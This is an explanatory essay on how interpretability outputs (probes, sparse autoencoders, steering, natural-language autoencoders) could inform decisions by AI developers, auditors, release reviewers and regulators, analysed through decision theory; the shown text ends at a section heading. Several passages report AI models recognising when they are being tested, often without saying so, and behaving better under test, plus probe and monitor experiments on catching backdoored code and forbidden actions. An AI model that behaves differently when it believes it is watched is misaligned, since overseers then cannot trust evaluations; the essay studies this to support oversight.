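# Matching interpretability results to the decisions AI overseers make

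## Who oversees AI systems, what they decide and what interpretability offers them

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain why AI models behave as they do, mostly by studying what happens inside them. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. For every input, the network computes more numbers, called activations. A developer can record all the weights and activations, but the raw numbers are hard for a person to interpret. Interpretability methods turn them into something a person can understand, such as a score, a coloured picture or a sentence.

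Some of the people who might want interpretability results are overseers, meaning people or bodies that have to make decisions about an AI system. A developer decides what to change in a model, an auditor decides whether it has an undisclosed flaw, a release reviewer decides whether it may go into use, and a regulator decides whether it complies with the law. They all already have other evidence, such as test scores and transcripts of what the model wrote, so an interpretability result matters to them only if it would change what they do.

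### One finding, four decisions

In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2 that included a measure of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that readouts of the model's internals connected this recognition to a concrete choice the model made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, while the earlier models reached it on 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the recognition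 changed the model's behaviour.

The developer has the most options for responding to that 43%. It can rewrite its tests to look more like ordinary use, remove training data that teaches the model what tests look like, retrain, or carry on. It has white-box access (to the weights and activations) and can repeat the measurement at any time, so its only pressing deadline is its own launch date. A false alarm wastes engineering time and computing power, and some instruments produce many of them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard detectors of test recognition classed over 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts had a benchmark's format. A missed warning is probably worse, because the developer goes on trusting tests on which the model behaves unusually well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports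 a small experiment, described there as tentative, in which a task contained a tempting shortcut and an added opening sentence told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%).

Auditors have less time and usually less access. They may work inside or outside the company, and they typically have to finish before the model is released. Outsiders may have only black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One claim it reviewed was that Anthropic's assessment, which drew partly on the company's own interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned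 goals. An auditor can respond to such a claim by asking for more access, rerunning a scenario in a more realistic form, reporting a flaw, or declining to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, came close to declining with Opus 4.6. According to the LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, it could not produce meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. Reporting a flaw that doesn't exist delays a sound model and damages the auditor's credibility, while missing a real flaw leaves everyone who relies on the audit unaware of it.

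Auditors can still learn a good deal with only black-box access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and its predecessor Opus 4.5 only 12.5%, even though Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted far less often (2.3% against 11.0%). Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), who cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, caution that a model's answer afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while it was working. Even so, an auditor with the institute's figures would already have had reason to distrust a fall in how often a model mentions being tested, without examining the model's internals.

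A release reviewer can approve the model, approve it with conditions, postpone it or refuse. Less visibly, a reviewer can change how much weight other evidence gets. Opus 4.6 scored better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's measure of spoken test awareness, but the company's system card (its published account of a model's tests) called the improvement "confounded", since the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it (quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*). A reviewer can also restate the risk. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence about behaviour and required no look inside the model. Reviewers work to a deadline and mostly read other people's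 summaries. Needless delay costs the company revenue and keeps a useful product from its users, while a mistaken approval exposes those users, and perhaps many others, to a model that is hard to recall.

Regulators are the overseers furthest from the model, and they normally see paperwork rather than activations. Depending on its statute, a regulator can demand documents, order a correction, impose a penalty or take no action. Legal procedure can take so long that the developer has replaced the model by the time the regulator rules. Interpretability could in principle let a developer prove to a regulator that a dangerous mechanism is absent, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, judge that problem largely unsolved even for models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator that acts on a spurious interpretability result burdens a lawful system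 and may lose in court, while one that dismisses a sound result lets the harm continue. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, fear a version of both errors, in which a regulator who has read that some method reveals a model's "true thoughts" treats its output as testimony and the lack of such output as exoneration.

### What the methods hand over

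Interpretability outputs differ in what they explain and how much of the model they cover. A local explanation concerns one input, while a global explanation concerns the whole model.

Feature attribution is local, meaning that it estimates which parts of an input counted most towards one output. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output moves and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The input's features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Suppose a credit model starts from a 20% risk of default. Income alone would raise the figure to 30%, debts alone to 40%, and the two together to 60%. Income therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 15. Debts add 20 or 30,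 an average of 25, and the two shares sum to the 40-point rise. With *d* features there are 2^*d* combinations to try, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. For images, attribution can be shown as a heatmap that colours the regions that mattered, such as the mouth in a photograph that a model has classed as smiling.

A counterfactual explanation, also local, gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank telling a rejected applicant that another $5,000 of income would have secured the loan. Formally, for an input *x* and a model *f*, the method searches for the nearest point *c* at which *f*(*c*) differs from *f*(*x*). Whoever sets the measure of distance decides what counts as "nearest", and the nearest point may require a change that no applicant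 could make, such as becoming ten years younger.

Influence functions help identify which training examples lie behind an output. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its error on one case would change if a given training example had counted slightly more. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed staff at an insurer that hoped to use them to show customers which earlier drivers had shaped their premiums. The method mostly returned outliers who influenced everybody's premium, and it was too slow for customers to see the results.

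LIME, the common forms of SHAP and many counterfactual searches need only a model's inputs and outputs. Influence functions need the weights and the training data, and the methods described below need activations, so an auditor or regulator with black-box access cannot use either.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes for test recognition from pairs of texts in which a user asks the assistant whether it knows it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in one text and no in the other. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives a direction *v*. A new input with activations *h* gets the score *v*·*h*, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as "test". The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets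 and 80 model layers, and kept the best for each dataset. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead used passages from the model's own reasoning, contrasting those an annotator had marked as showing awareness with those that showed none. A probe's score describes one case, but the share of high scores across many cases describes the model's general tendency on that kind of input.

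Donnelly and colleagues built a check on such scores by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the recognition in its written reasoning. The symbol labelled the cases in which the model had recognised a test. Ordinary models provide no such label. The researchers then tried ten probes, along with the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and Activation Oracles, copies of the model that answer questions about an activation. None of these recovered the label reliably, although the cues that revealed the tests were conspicuous. The result comes from one artificially trained model, so it does not show that the 43% for Mythos 5.2 is wrong, but a reviewer should ask how anyone checked that figure.

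A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover more properties than a probe because nobody has to choose the property in advance. It splits each activation into a combination of a few features drawn from a very large dictionary. The dictionary is global, at least for the layer it comes from, while the list of active features describes one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not features that people can understand. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. A feature that responds to exam questions and benchmark instructions might be labelled "being tested" when it only tracks multiple-choice layout. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a label can predict the feature's activity well and then fail when the data change.

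Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. If pushing a model towards "this is real use" makes it take more shortcuts, the direction has some effect on its good conduct in tests, which a probe's score alone could not establish. A large push degrades everything the model writes, and Donnelly and colleagues settled on 10 to 12% of the activation's magnitude at each of six layers. A claim about the model requires a consistent effect over many inputs, not a single steered answer.

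A circuit is an account of the intermediate steps between an input and an output. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's features showed "Texas" becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention counts as evidence because it could have refuted the explanation. However, each graph covers a single prompt and takes many hours of human effort, and the features belong to a substitute network that imitates the original.

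Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) may offer the same sort of insight without the labour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short English description, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover *h* from that description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. For instance, when the model has read the first line of a couplet, the description may show that it is planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Each description covers one activation, from one layer, at one point in the input text.

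*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of its NLA method, reports signs of test awareness in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behaviour in coding, where the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. The readout could be useful where it differs from the transcript, as it does on the destructive-behaviour test. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. A state that encoded benchmark formatting, or the artificial feel of a prompt, would pass the same checks as a belief that a test is under way. Anthropic concedes that NLA text sometimes includes invented details, and says it reads the text for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

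### Who has used explanations so far

Interest in matching explanations to audiences is older than most of these methods. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations had used them. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The people reading the results were mostly the engineers who had built the models. Of the eight deployments the study lists, five served machine learning engineers, and the rest served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Nobody reported deploying a global method. Financial firms wanted explanations for the internal audits that their regulators require, mainly to check whether a small change in an input produced an unexpectedly large change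 in the output.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Auditors were breakers, who checked models against legal requirements. Several builders were uneasy about the attribution methods LIME and SHAP; one, in finance, found LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from one run to the next. Much of the reassurance in these companies came from other sources. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a "white paper" together early on, explaining what each input feature meant and why using it would not break the law. Auditors who had this document had already settled some of the questions that a later attribution score might address.

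In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that sorting people by role conflates what they know with what they need. An auditor with little training in machine learning may still need detail about single cases, and doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnosis but need different explanations of it. They instead describe knowledge (formal, practical or personal) separately from needs, which they arrange as two broad goals, seven objectives and five tasks. Detecting discriminatory behaviour, for example, is a task that can help an engineer debug a model, a compliance officer check it against a standard, or a rejected applicant contest a decision. On this view, knowing that someone is an auditor is little help in choosing which output to supply until the decision is specified. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus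 and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop that aimed to give academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers a shared language, because these groups had so rarely discussed explainability together.

### Matching outputs to actions

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable when its findings about a model help somebody decide what to do in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. By actions they mean decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They grade work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to an exact specification. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. For example, a report that a model often recognises when it is being tested is low on both. It would be more concrete if it listed which test scenarios to rewrite.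 Its validation would improve once somebody had rewritten them and measured the model's behaviour again.

The paper accepts that exploratory work can score low on both dimensions and still prove valuable, which leaves open whether usefulness is the right standard for all research. It is less forgiving about current habits. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. To help researchers choose an audience, Orgad and colleagues match five groups with actions and outputs:

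| Audience | Example of an action | Output wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of single data points; ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of model errors |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in terms of the domain's own features |
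| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust their own behaviour | A plain, high-level rationale; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The table has no row for release reviewers, and it groups auditors with policymakers although an auditor hunting for a hidden flaw needs far more than a summary. The missing columns are a larger gap. The table lists an action for each audience but no alternative, so it cannot show what a policymaker would have done without the output. It also gives no threshold to help a reviewer decide whether test awareness should delay a release at 10% of transcripts, at 43% or at no level. And it has no place for the evidence an overseer already holds, such as the answers the UK AI Security Institute obtained by asking. Orgad and colleagues partly address this last point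 elsewhere in the paper, where they want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler ones such as prompting. With all three additions, an overseer could estimate what a result would be worth before obtaining it, which decision theorists call the value of information. The 43% is the kind of system-level summary that the table assigns to policymakers and auditors, but without an estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, it doesn't help either of them choose between actions.

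## How to tell whether a result could change a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, covers everything missing from that table. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman criticizes Orgad and colleagues for these omissions, along with a Google DeepMind proposal to judge methods by whether they solve problems on the way to artificial general intelligence. Both proposals would have researchers test their methods on concrete tasks. Hullman replies that a task such as detecting whether a model was trained on toxic data could mean many different things, depending on what the auditor gets to see, how the experimenter scores the answers and how common toxic training is. If auditors with a new tool barely improve, nobody can tell without those details whether the tool failed, the task left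 no room for improvement, or the auditors were aiming at a different score from the one the experimenter used.

Decision theory also puts an amount on the difference a result makes, which an overseer can compare with the cost of getting the result.

### From a list of actions to a value

The test begins with a list of the available actions, which has to include doing nothing. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), which tests whether estimates of a model's internals lead to good actions, gives an example of why. Erramilli used predictors to choose which attention heads (components that carry information between words) to switch off in GPT-2, a small language model, so as to weaken its preference for the right answer by a set amount. For the smallest amount, even the predictor that led to the best edits had an average error 46% larger than switching off nothing would have had.

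The state is the unknown fact that determines which action is best, such as whether a model has a serious defect. The payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. The prior is the probability the overseer gives each state before seeing the result. The signal *V* is the result itself, and to use it the overseer has to know how often each value *v* occurs in each state. For the 43% reported for Mythos 5.2, a reviewer doesn't know how much more likely such a figure is if a model behaves worse in use than in tests. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) calls a decision problem well defined when these parts determine a best response, because only then can an experimenter say that somebody's decision was flawed.

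Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal of this kind and value it by how much it raises the expected payoff. An earlier version of the paper lists the same three people in another order, as Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025). The framework rests on two quantities, the best expected payoff without the signal and the best with it:

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

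R(V) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

In the first line, the overseer picks one action based on the prior alone. In the second, the overseer sees *v*, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks the best action for that *v*, and averages the payoff over all possible values of *v*. The value of information is the difference, R(V) − R(∅). It is never negative for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore the signal. It is zero whenever the same action is best for every value of *v*, even if the signal is interesting.

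### A release decision in numbers

A hypothetical reviewer can release a model or hold it back. Releasing a sound model scores 1, releasing a defective one scores −20, and holding scores 0 either way. If *p* is the probability of a defect, the expected score for releasing is (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1/21, about 4.8%. Without further evidence, the reviewer should hold at a prior of 10%, for a score of 0, and release at a prior of 1%, for an expected score of 0.79.

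Detector A reads the model's activations. It catches 80% of defects and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models. At the 10% prior, 100 of every 1,000 models are defective, and the detector flags 80 of those and 90 of the sound ones. Releasing the flagged models would bring 90 − 20 × 80 = −1,510, so the reviewer holds them. Releasing the other 20 defective and 810 sound models brings 810 − 20 × 20 = 410. The detector is therefore worth 0.41 per model, since the reviewer would get 0 without it.

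At the 1% prior, 10 of the thousand models are defective. The detector flags 8 of them, along with 99 sound ones. Releasing all 107 would yield 99 − 160 = −61, so the reviewer holds them and avoids that loss. Releasing the other 893 yields 891 − 40 = 851. The detector therefore raises the average payoff per model from 0.79 to 0.851, a gain of about 0.06.

Detector B has the same false alarm rate but catches only 40% of defects. At the 10% prior, it misses 60 defective models per thousand. Releasing the unflagged group would bring 810 − 1,200 = −390, so the reviewer holds every model whatever the detector shows. At the 1% prior, it flags 4 defective and 99 sound models. Releasing even these flagged models would bring 99 − 80 = 19, so the reviewer releases everything. The detector is informative in both cases, since an alarm raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 31%, or from 1% to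 4%. But it has no value for this decision because neither change crosses the 4.8% line.

The same detector is useful when the reviewer starts exactly on that line. In that case, 100 of 2,100 models are defective. The reviewer holds the flagged models. The unflagged group contains 60 defective and 1,800 sound models and brings a total of 600, or about 0.29 per model across all 2,100.

| Prior chance of a defect | Best choice without a detector | Value of detector A | Value of detector B |
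|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release (pays 0.79) | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1/21, about 4.8% | Either (pays 0) | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 10% | Hold (pays 0) | 0.41 | 0 |
| 20% | Hold (pays 0) | 0 | 0 |

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient, and medicine has formulas for the range of priors in which a test can matter. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the version that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. For a detector with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the payoffs above, the limits are:

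lower limit = f / (f + 20c)

upper limit = (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + 20(1 − c))

If the prior is below the lower limit, the release should go ahead even if the detector raises an alarm, and if it is above the upper limit, the release should be blocked even if there is no alarm. Detector A can change the decision for priors between about 0.6% and 18%, and detector B only between about 1.2% and 7%. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth running even within its range. At the 1% prior, a month of interpretability work that performed like detector A would be worth doing only if it cost less than 6% of what a sound release brings in.

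### What the overseer already holds

Now suppose the reviewer with the 10% prior already has a behavioural test as good as detector A and is considering adding a probe with the same error rates. If the probe misses the same defects as the test and raises the same false alarms, both flag exactly the same models. The group that passes both still contains 20 defective and 810 sound models, so the reviewer still releases it and the payoff stays at 0.41. The probe therefore adds no value for this reviewer, although it would have been worth 0.41 to a reviewer with no other test.

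The probe's value depends on how its errors overlap with the test's. If the errors were independent, the probe would flag 16 of the 20 defects that the test missed, but using it would also hold back 81 sound models. The payoff would still rise to about 0.65. A probe that missed the same defects as the test but raised independent false alarms would still be worth about 0.08, because it would clear sound models that the test had wrongly flagged.

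The overlap can also make a signal more valuable, as it does for detector B. Alone, B was worth nothing at the 10% prior. But a model that has passed the behavioural test has only a 2.4% chance of a defect, which is within the range where B is useful. If the two tests' errors are independent, B adds about 0.08 to the payoff. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the quantity that matters is typically a signal's joint value with what the human already knows, rather than its value alone.

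Machine learning researchers can directly measure how much a model's internal representation adds to a baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on the baseline together with the representation, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance is the representation's contribution.

Erramilli found a redundant signal of this kind in an experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment used pairs of requests to an assistant for the same operation on the same file, one with permission and one without. A controller could block the riskiest 10% of requests and escalate the next 10%. A probe distinguished permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, yet the controller's average loss was 3.33 because the probe ranked a forbidden read as high as a forbidden deletion. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation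 made it slightly worse at ranking forbidden requests above permitted ones, but cut the loss to 2.16. Erramilli then replaced the probe's score with the scores the model itself gave to "block" and "allow" in its output, again multiplied by severity. This cut the loss to 1.744, close to the 1.740 that perfect knowledge would have given, so a controller that could read those output scores did not need the probe.

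That result does not hold everywhere. In a second task, 1% of submitted programs contained a backdoor, and the controller could inspect 2% of all submissions. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B let through 2.7 backdoors on average, compared with 9.2 for a monitor built on the model's output scores. When Erramilli repeated the design on Qwen3.5-9B, the same kind of probe let through 6.6 and the output-score monitor 5.1, although a probe read at another point in the text did better than either. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, describes direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed. Erramilli advises trying the model's output first and, if that isn't enough, trying a baseline trained on the input text.

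Hullman and colleagues define three separate values that account for what the overseer already knows. *X* stands for the information about a case, *Z* for an explanation, and *H* for the decisions people make without the explanation.

The theoretical value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. A person could gain R(Z) − R(∅) of this from the explanation alone. The rest would come from information in the case that an explanation might help a person use.

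The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H). To calculate R(H), the researchers give people's decisions to an ideal reasoner, who corrects for any bias and acts on the remaining information. The explanation supplies R(H, Z) − R(H) of this value. That amount is zero if people already use the explanation's information without seeing the explanation, as with the probe that duplicated the behavioural test.

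The behavioural value is the difference in average payoff between real decision-makers with the explanation and without it, ideally measured in a randomised experiment. Unlike the other two values, it can be negative. For example, at the 10% prior, an ideal reasoner ignores detector B and gains nothing from it, but a reviewer who releases every model it doesn't flag releases 60 defective models in every thousand and loses 0.39 per model compared with holding them all. In the paper's reanalysis of two experiments with people, explanations helped in the one where people had used little of the available information.

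### Explanations computed from known inputs and outputs

Many explanations are calculated entirely from information the overseer already has. For example, a loan officer who receives SHAP values already has the applicant's file and the model's prediction. Hullman and colleagues prove that if an explanation *Z* is a fixed function of the input *X* and the prediction *Ŷ*, it adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

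Once the reasoner knows *x* and *ŷ*, only one explanation *z* is possible, and it is the same in every state of the world. So the probability of seeing *x*, *ŷ* and *z* in state *s* equals the probability of seeing *x* and *ŷ* in that state. Bayes' rule then gives the same beliefs with or without *z*, so the same action is best and the payoff cannot change. Statisticians call one signal a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other alone. David Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal, whatever the payoffs.

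Hullman concludes that the task sets the ceiling on performance, and that changing the explanation method cannot raise it. Researchers should therefore calculate the ceiling before running an experiment. If it barely exceeds what the prior alone would achieve, no explanation could show much benefit, and the experiment is a poor test of explanation methods.

The paper describes two ways the same explanation can still help people, who are not ideal reasoners. Some people form inaccurate beliefs because working from the raw features takes too much effort, and a summary of the important features may bring them closer to the right probability. Others hold accurate beliefs but choose erratically, and an explanation may help them judge whether the model's prediction is correct, and so when to follow it. Neither benefit reaches someone who knows nothing about how the features, the predictions and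 the truth are related. That person needs an explanation that gives the probability directly.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general principle with an intercepted message in code. Strictly, the coded message contains all the information in the original, because unlimited computing power would recover it. But a reader without that power can't use it until somebody decrypts it. The paper therefore measures information relative to the predictions an observer can make, and by that measure processing can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise defines information by what an observer with limited computing power can learn.

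The same argument arose in probing research, where an earlier analysis had concluded that a language model's representation of a sentence holds exactly the same information as the sentence, which made the purpose of probing unclear. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, answer that this is true only for someone who knows the true probabilities. For an agent still learning them from limited data, processing the sentence can help. Information can also make predictions worse, as when an agent wrongly believes that two unrelated quantities tend to match and uses one to predict the other. The ideal reasoner is still a useful benchmark, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) says explicitly that the framework doesn't require real people to reason that way.

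### When the unknown is the model itself

A loan officer wants to know about the applicant, but an auditor or release reviewer usually wants to know about the model, and the proof doesn't apply to that case. The proof assumes that the same *x* and *ŷ* produce the same explanation in every state. If the state is which model is running, and the explanation comes from that model's weights or activations, two models can give the same answer to the same prompt and still produce different explanations.

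Suppose a sound model and a defective one answer every test prompt identically because the defect appears only after a phrase that no test contains. The transcripts are then worth nothing for telling the models apart. The proposition does not limit a detector that works on the weights to the information in the transcripts. If such a detector performs like detector A, it is still worth 0.41 at the 10% prior. It may perform much worse, since current methods may be unable to find the difference in the weights.

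The proposition holds if the weights count as part of what the overseer already has. Every probe score or list of SAE features is computed from the weights and an input, so it is a garbling of them, and an ideal reasoner with the weights would not need it. This version is correct but is little help to real overseers, who can't find a defect by looking at billions of numbers. An interpretability output gives a developer, who has the weights, existing information in usable form, but it can be new information in the strict sense for an auditor who has only black-box access and receives the output from the developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should have more than black-box access.

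Black-box testing could in principle expose a behavioural defect given enough prompts, but the number needed can be impractically large. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses activations to estimate the probability of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, where ordinary random sampling is infeasible. In an earlier study of small models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two alternatives to random sampling. One extrapolated from the model's internal values. The other, importance sampling, searched for inputs that provoke the rare output and corrected the estimate for having searched. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The internal values would therefore help an overseer who would otherwise sample at random, but might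 add nothing for one who could use importance sampling.

### A simulated audit

Hullman and colleagues apply their framework to an audit of this kind. They trained two small language models on a public collection of online comments, one on the toxic comments and the other on the non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the models at random to continue it. The auditor had to say which model had produced the continuation, and scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In some conditions, the auditor also saw one to five features from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 hidden units, each with a short English description. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, wrote the descriptions and stood in for the human auditors.

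The gains in accuracy were small. One or two features made no measurable difference. Three features raised accuracy by 0.02, four by 0.03, and five by 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05), or about four more right answers in every hundred. The theoretical value, by contrast, rose up to three features and then levelled off close to the ceiling. Hullman and colleagues infer that the simulated auditor was not using all the available information, and suggest training as a remedy.

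The experiment is better evidence for the method of analysis than for sparse autoencoders. Only the prompt with features described Qwen3-14B as a model security analyst, so some of the 0.04 could come from the wording. The question in both prompts was whether the model was toxic or harmful, not what it was trained on. Neither prompt included the proportion of toxic models or the scoring rule, although participants need both according to Hullman's essay. It is also unknown whether people would gain more or less than Qwen3-14B from the same descriptions.

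The audit is also an awkward running example for the claim about ceilings in Hullman's essay. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the test text alone cannot reveal which model was running. Any useful information has to come from the continuation or the features, and if the features come from the activations of the model under audit, they could contain information that the text and continuation do not. The estimation procedure hides this possibility because it sorts the cases by explanation and prediction before grouping similar texts within each class. The benchmark for "the information in the case" therefore includes the explanation from the start. To learn what the features add to a transcript, an overseer needs to compare an ideal reasoner who has the text and continuation with one who also has the features.

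### Unknown priors and payoffs

Overseers rarely know the probabilities and payoffs this method requires. No reviewer can say with confidence that a model has a 10% chance of a serious defect, or that releasing a defective model would be twenty times as bad as releasing a sound one would be good. Hullman accepts that someone has to choose how to set up the problem, and proposes testing a signal against a class of payoff rules instead of just one.

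When the state has two values, the paper needs only a simple family of rules, each defined by a threshold μ, the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. In the release example, μ is 1/21. The paper relies on Hu and Wu's result that if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every μ between 0 and 1, it is worth at least as much under any payoffs. Detector A meets this condition against detector B, so a reviewer who can have only one should choose A, whatever the payoffs.

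It is harder to tell this way whether a single signal is worth having. Hullman and colleagues propose taking the signal's lowest value over all μ from 0 to 1. Read literally, that minimum is zero even for a perfect signal, because when μ is 0 or 1 the same action is right whatever the state. The reviewer therefore has to name a plausible range of thresholds. At the 10% prior, a model has a 47% chance of a defect after an alarm from detector A and a 2.4% chance after silence, so the detector helps any reviewer whose threshold lies between those figures. For detector B the range is 6.9% to 31%, which excludes the reviewer in the example, whose threshold is 4.8%.

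Medical researchers have worked this way for years. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) plots the benefit of a test over a range of risk thresholds and compares it with treating everybody and treating nobody. Its example is a statistical model that predicts prostate biopsy results, tested on data from 740 men, about a quarter of whom had cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk, but not below, implicitly counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. The model did better than biopsying everybody or nobody throughout that range, so nobody had to agree on a single threshold.

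The thresholds overseers state may not match the harms at stake. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, most doctors said they would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of the treatment came to about 2% or 3%. One explanation is that doctors consider harm they cause worse than harm they fail to prevent. A release reviewer could lean toward approving or blocking a release, depending on whether they would feel more responsible for a delay or a defective release.

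The prior is harder to obtain than in medicine, because there is no equivalent of the 740 biopsies, which would be a large set of released models whose defects are all known. A rough range may still be enough. With the payoffs above, a reviewer who knows only that the chance of a defect is between 2% and 15% can conclude that detector A is worth consulting.

That conclusion depends on the catch rate, which may be the least certain of these numbers. Researchers can measure it on models with planted defects, but natural defects may be harder to find. At the 10% prior, releasing every model that detector A doesn't flag is worthwhile only if the detector catches more than about 60% of natural defects.

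## What experiments with people show about explanations and decisions

An explanation can contain useful information and still fail to improve decisions, because people may ignore it, misread it or rely on it too much. To measure how much an explanation improves decisions, researchers give people a series of cases with an AI's answer to each, and show the explanations to only some participants. Most of these experiments have people decide whether to accept individual predictions. Far fewer have them look for faults in a model, which is closer to an auditor's job.

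### Accepting or overriding a prediction

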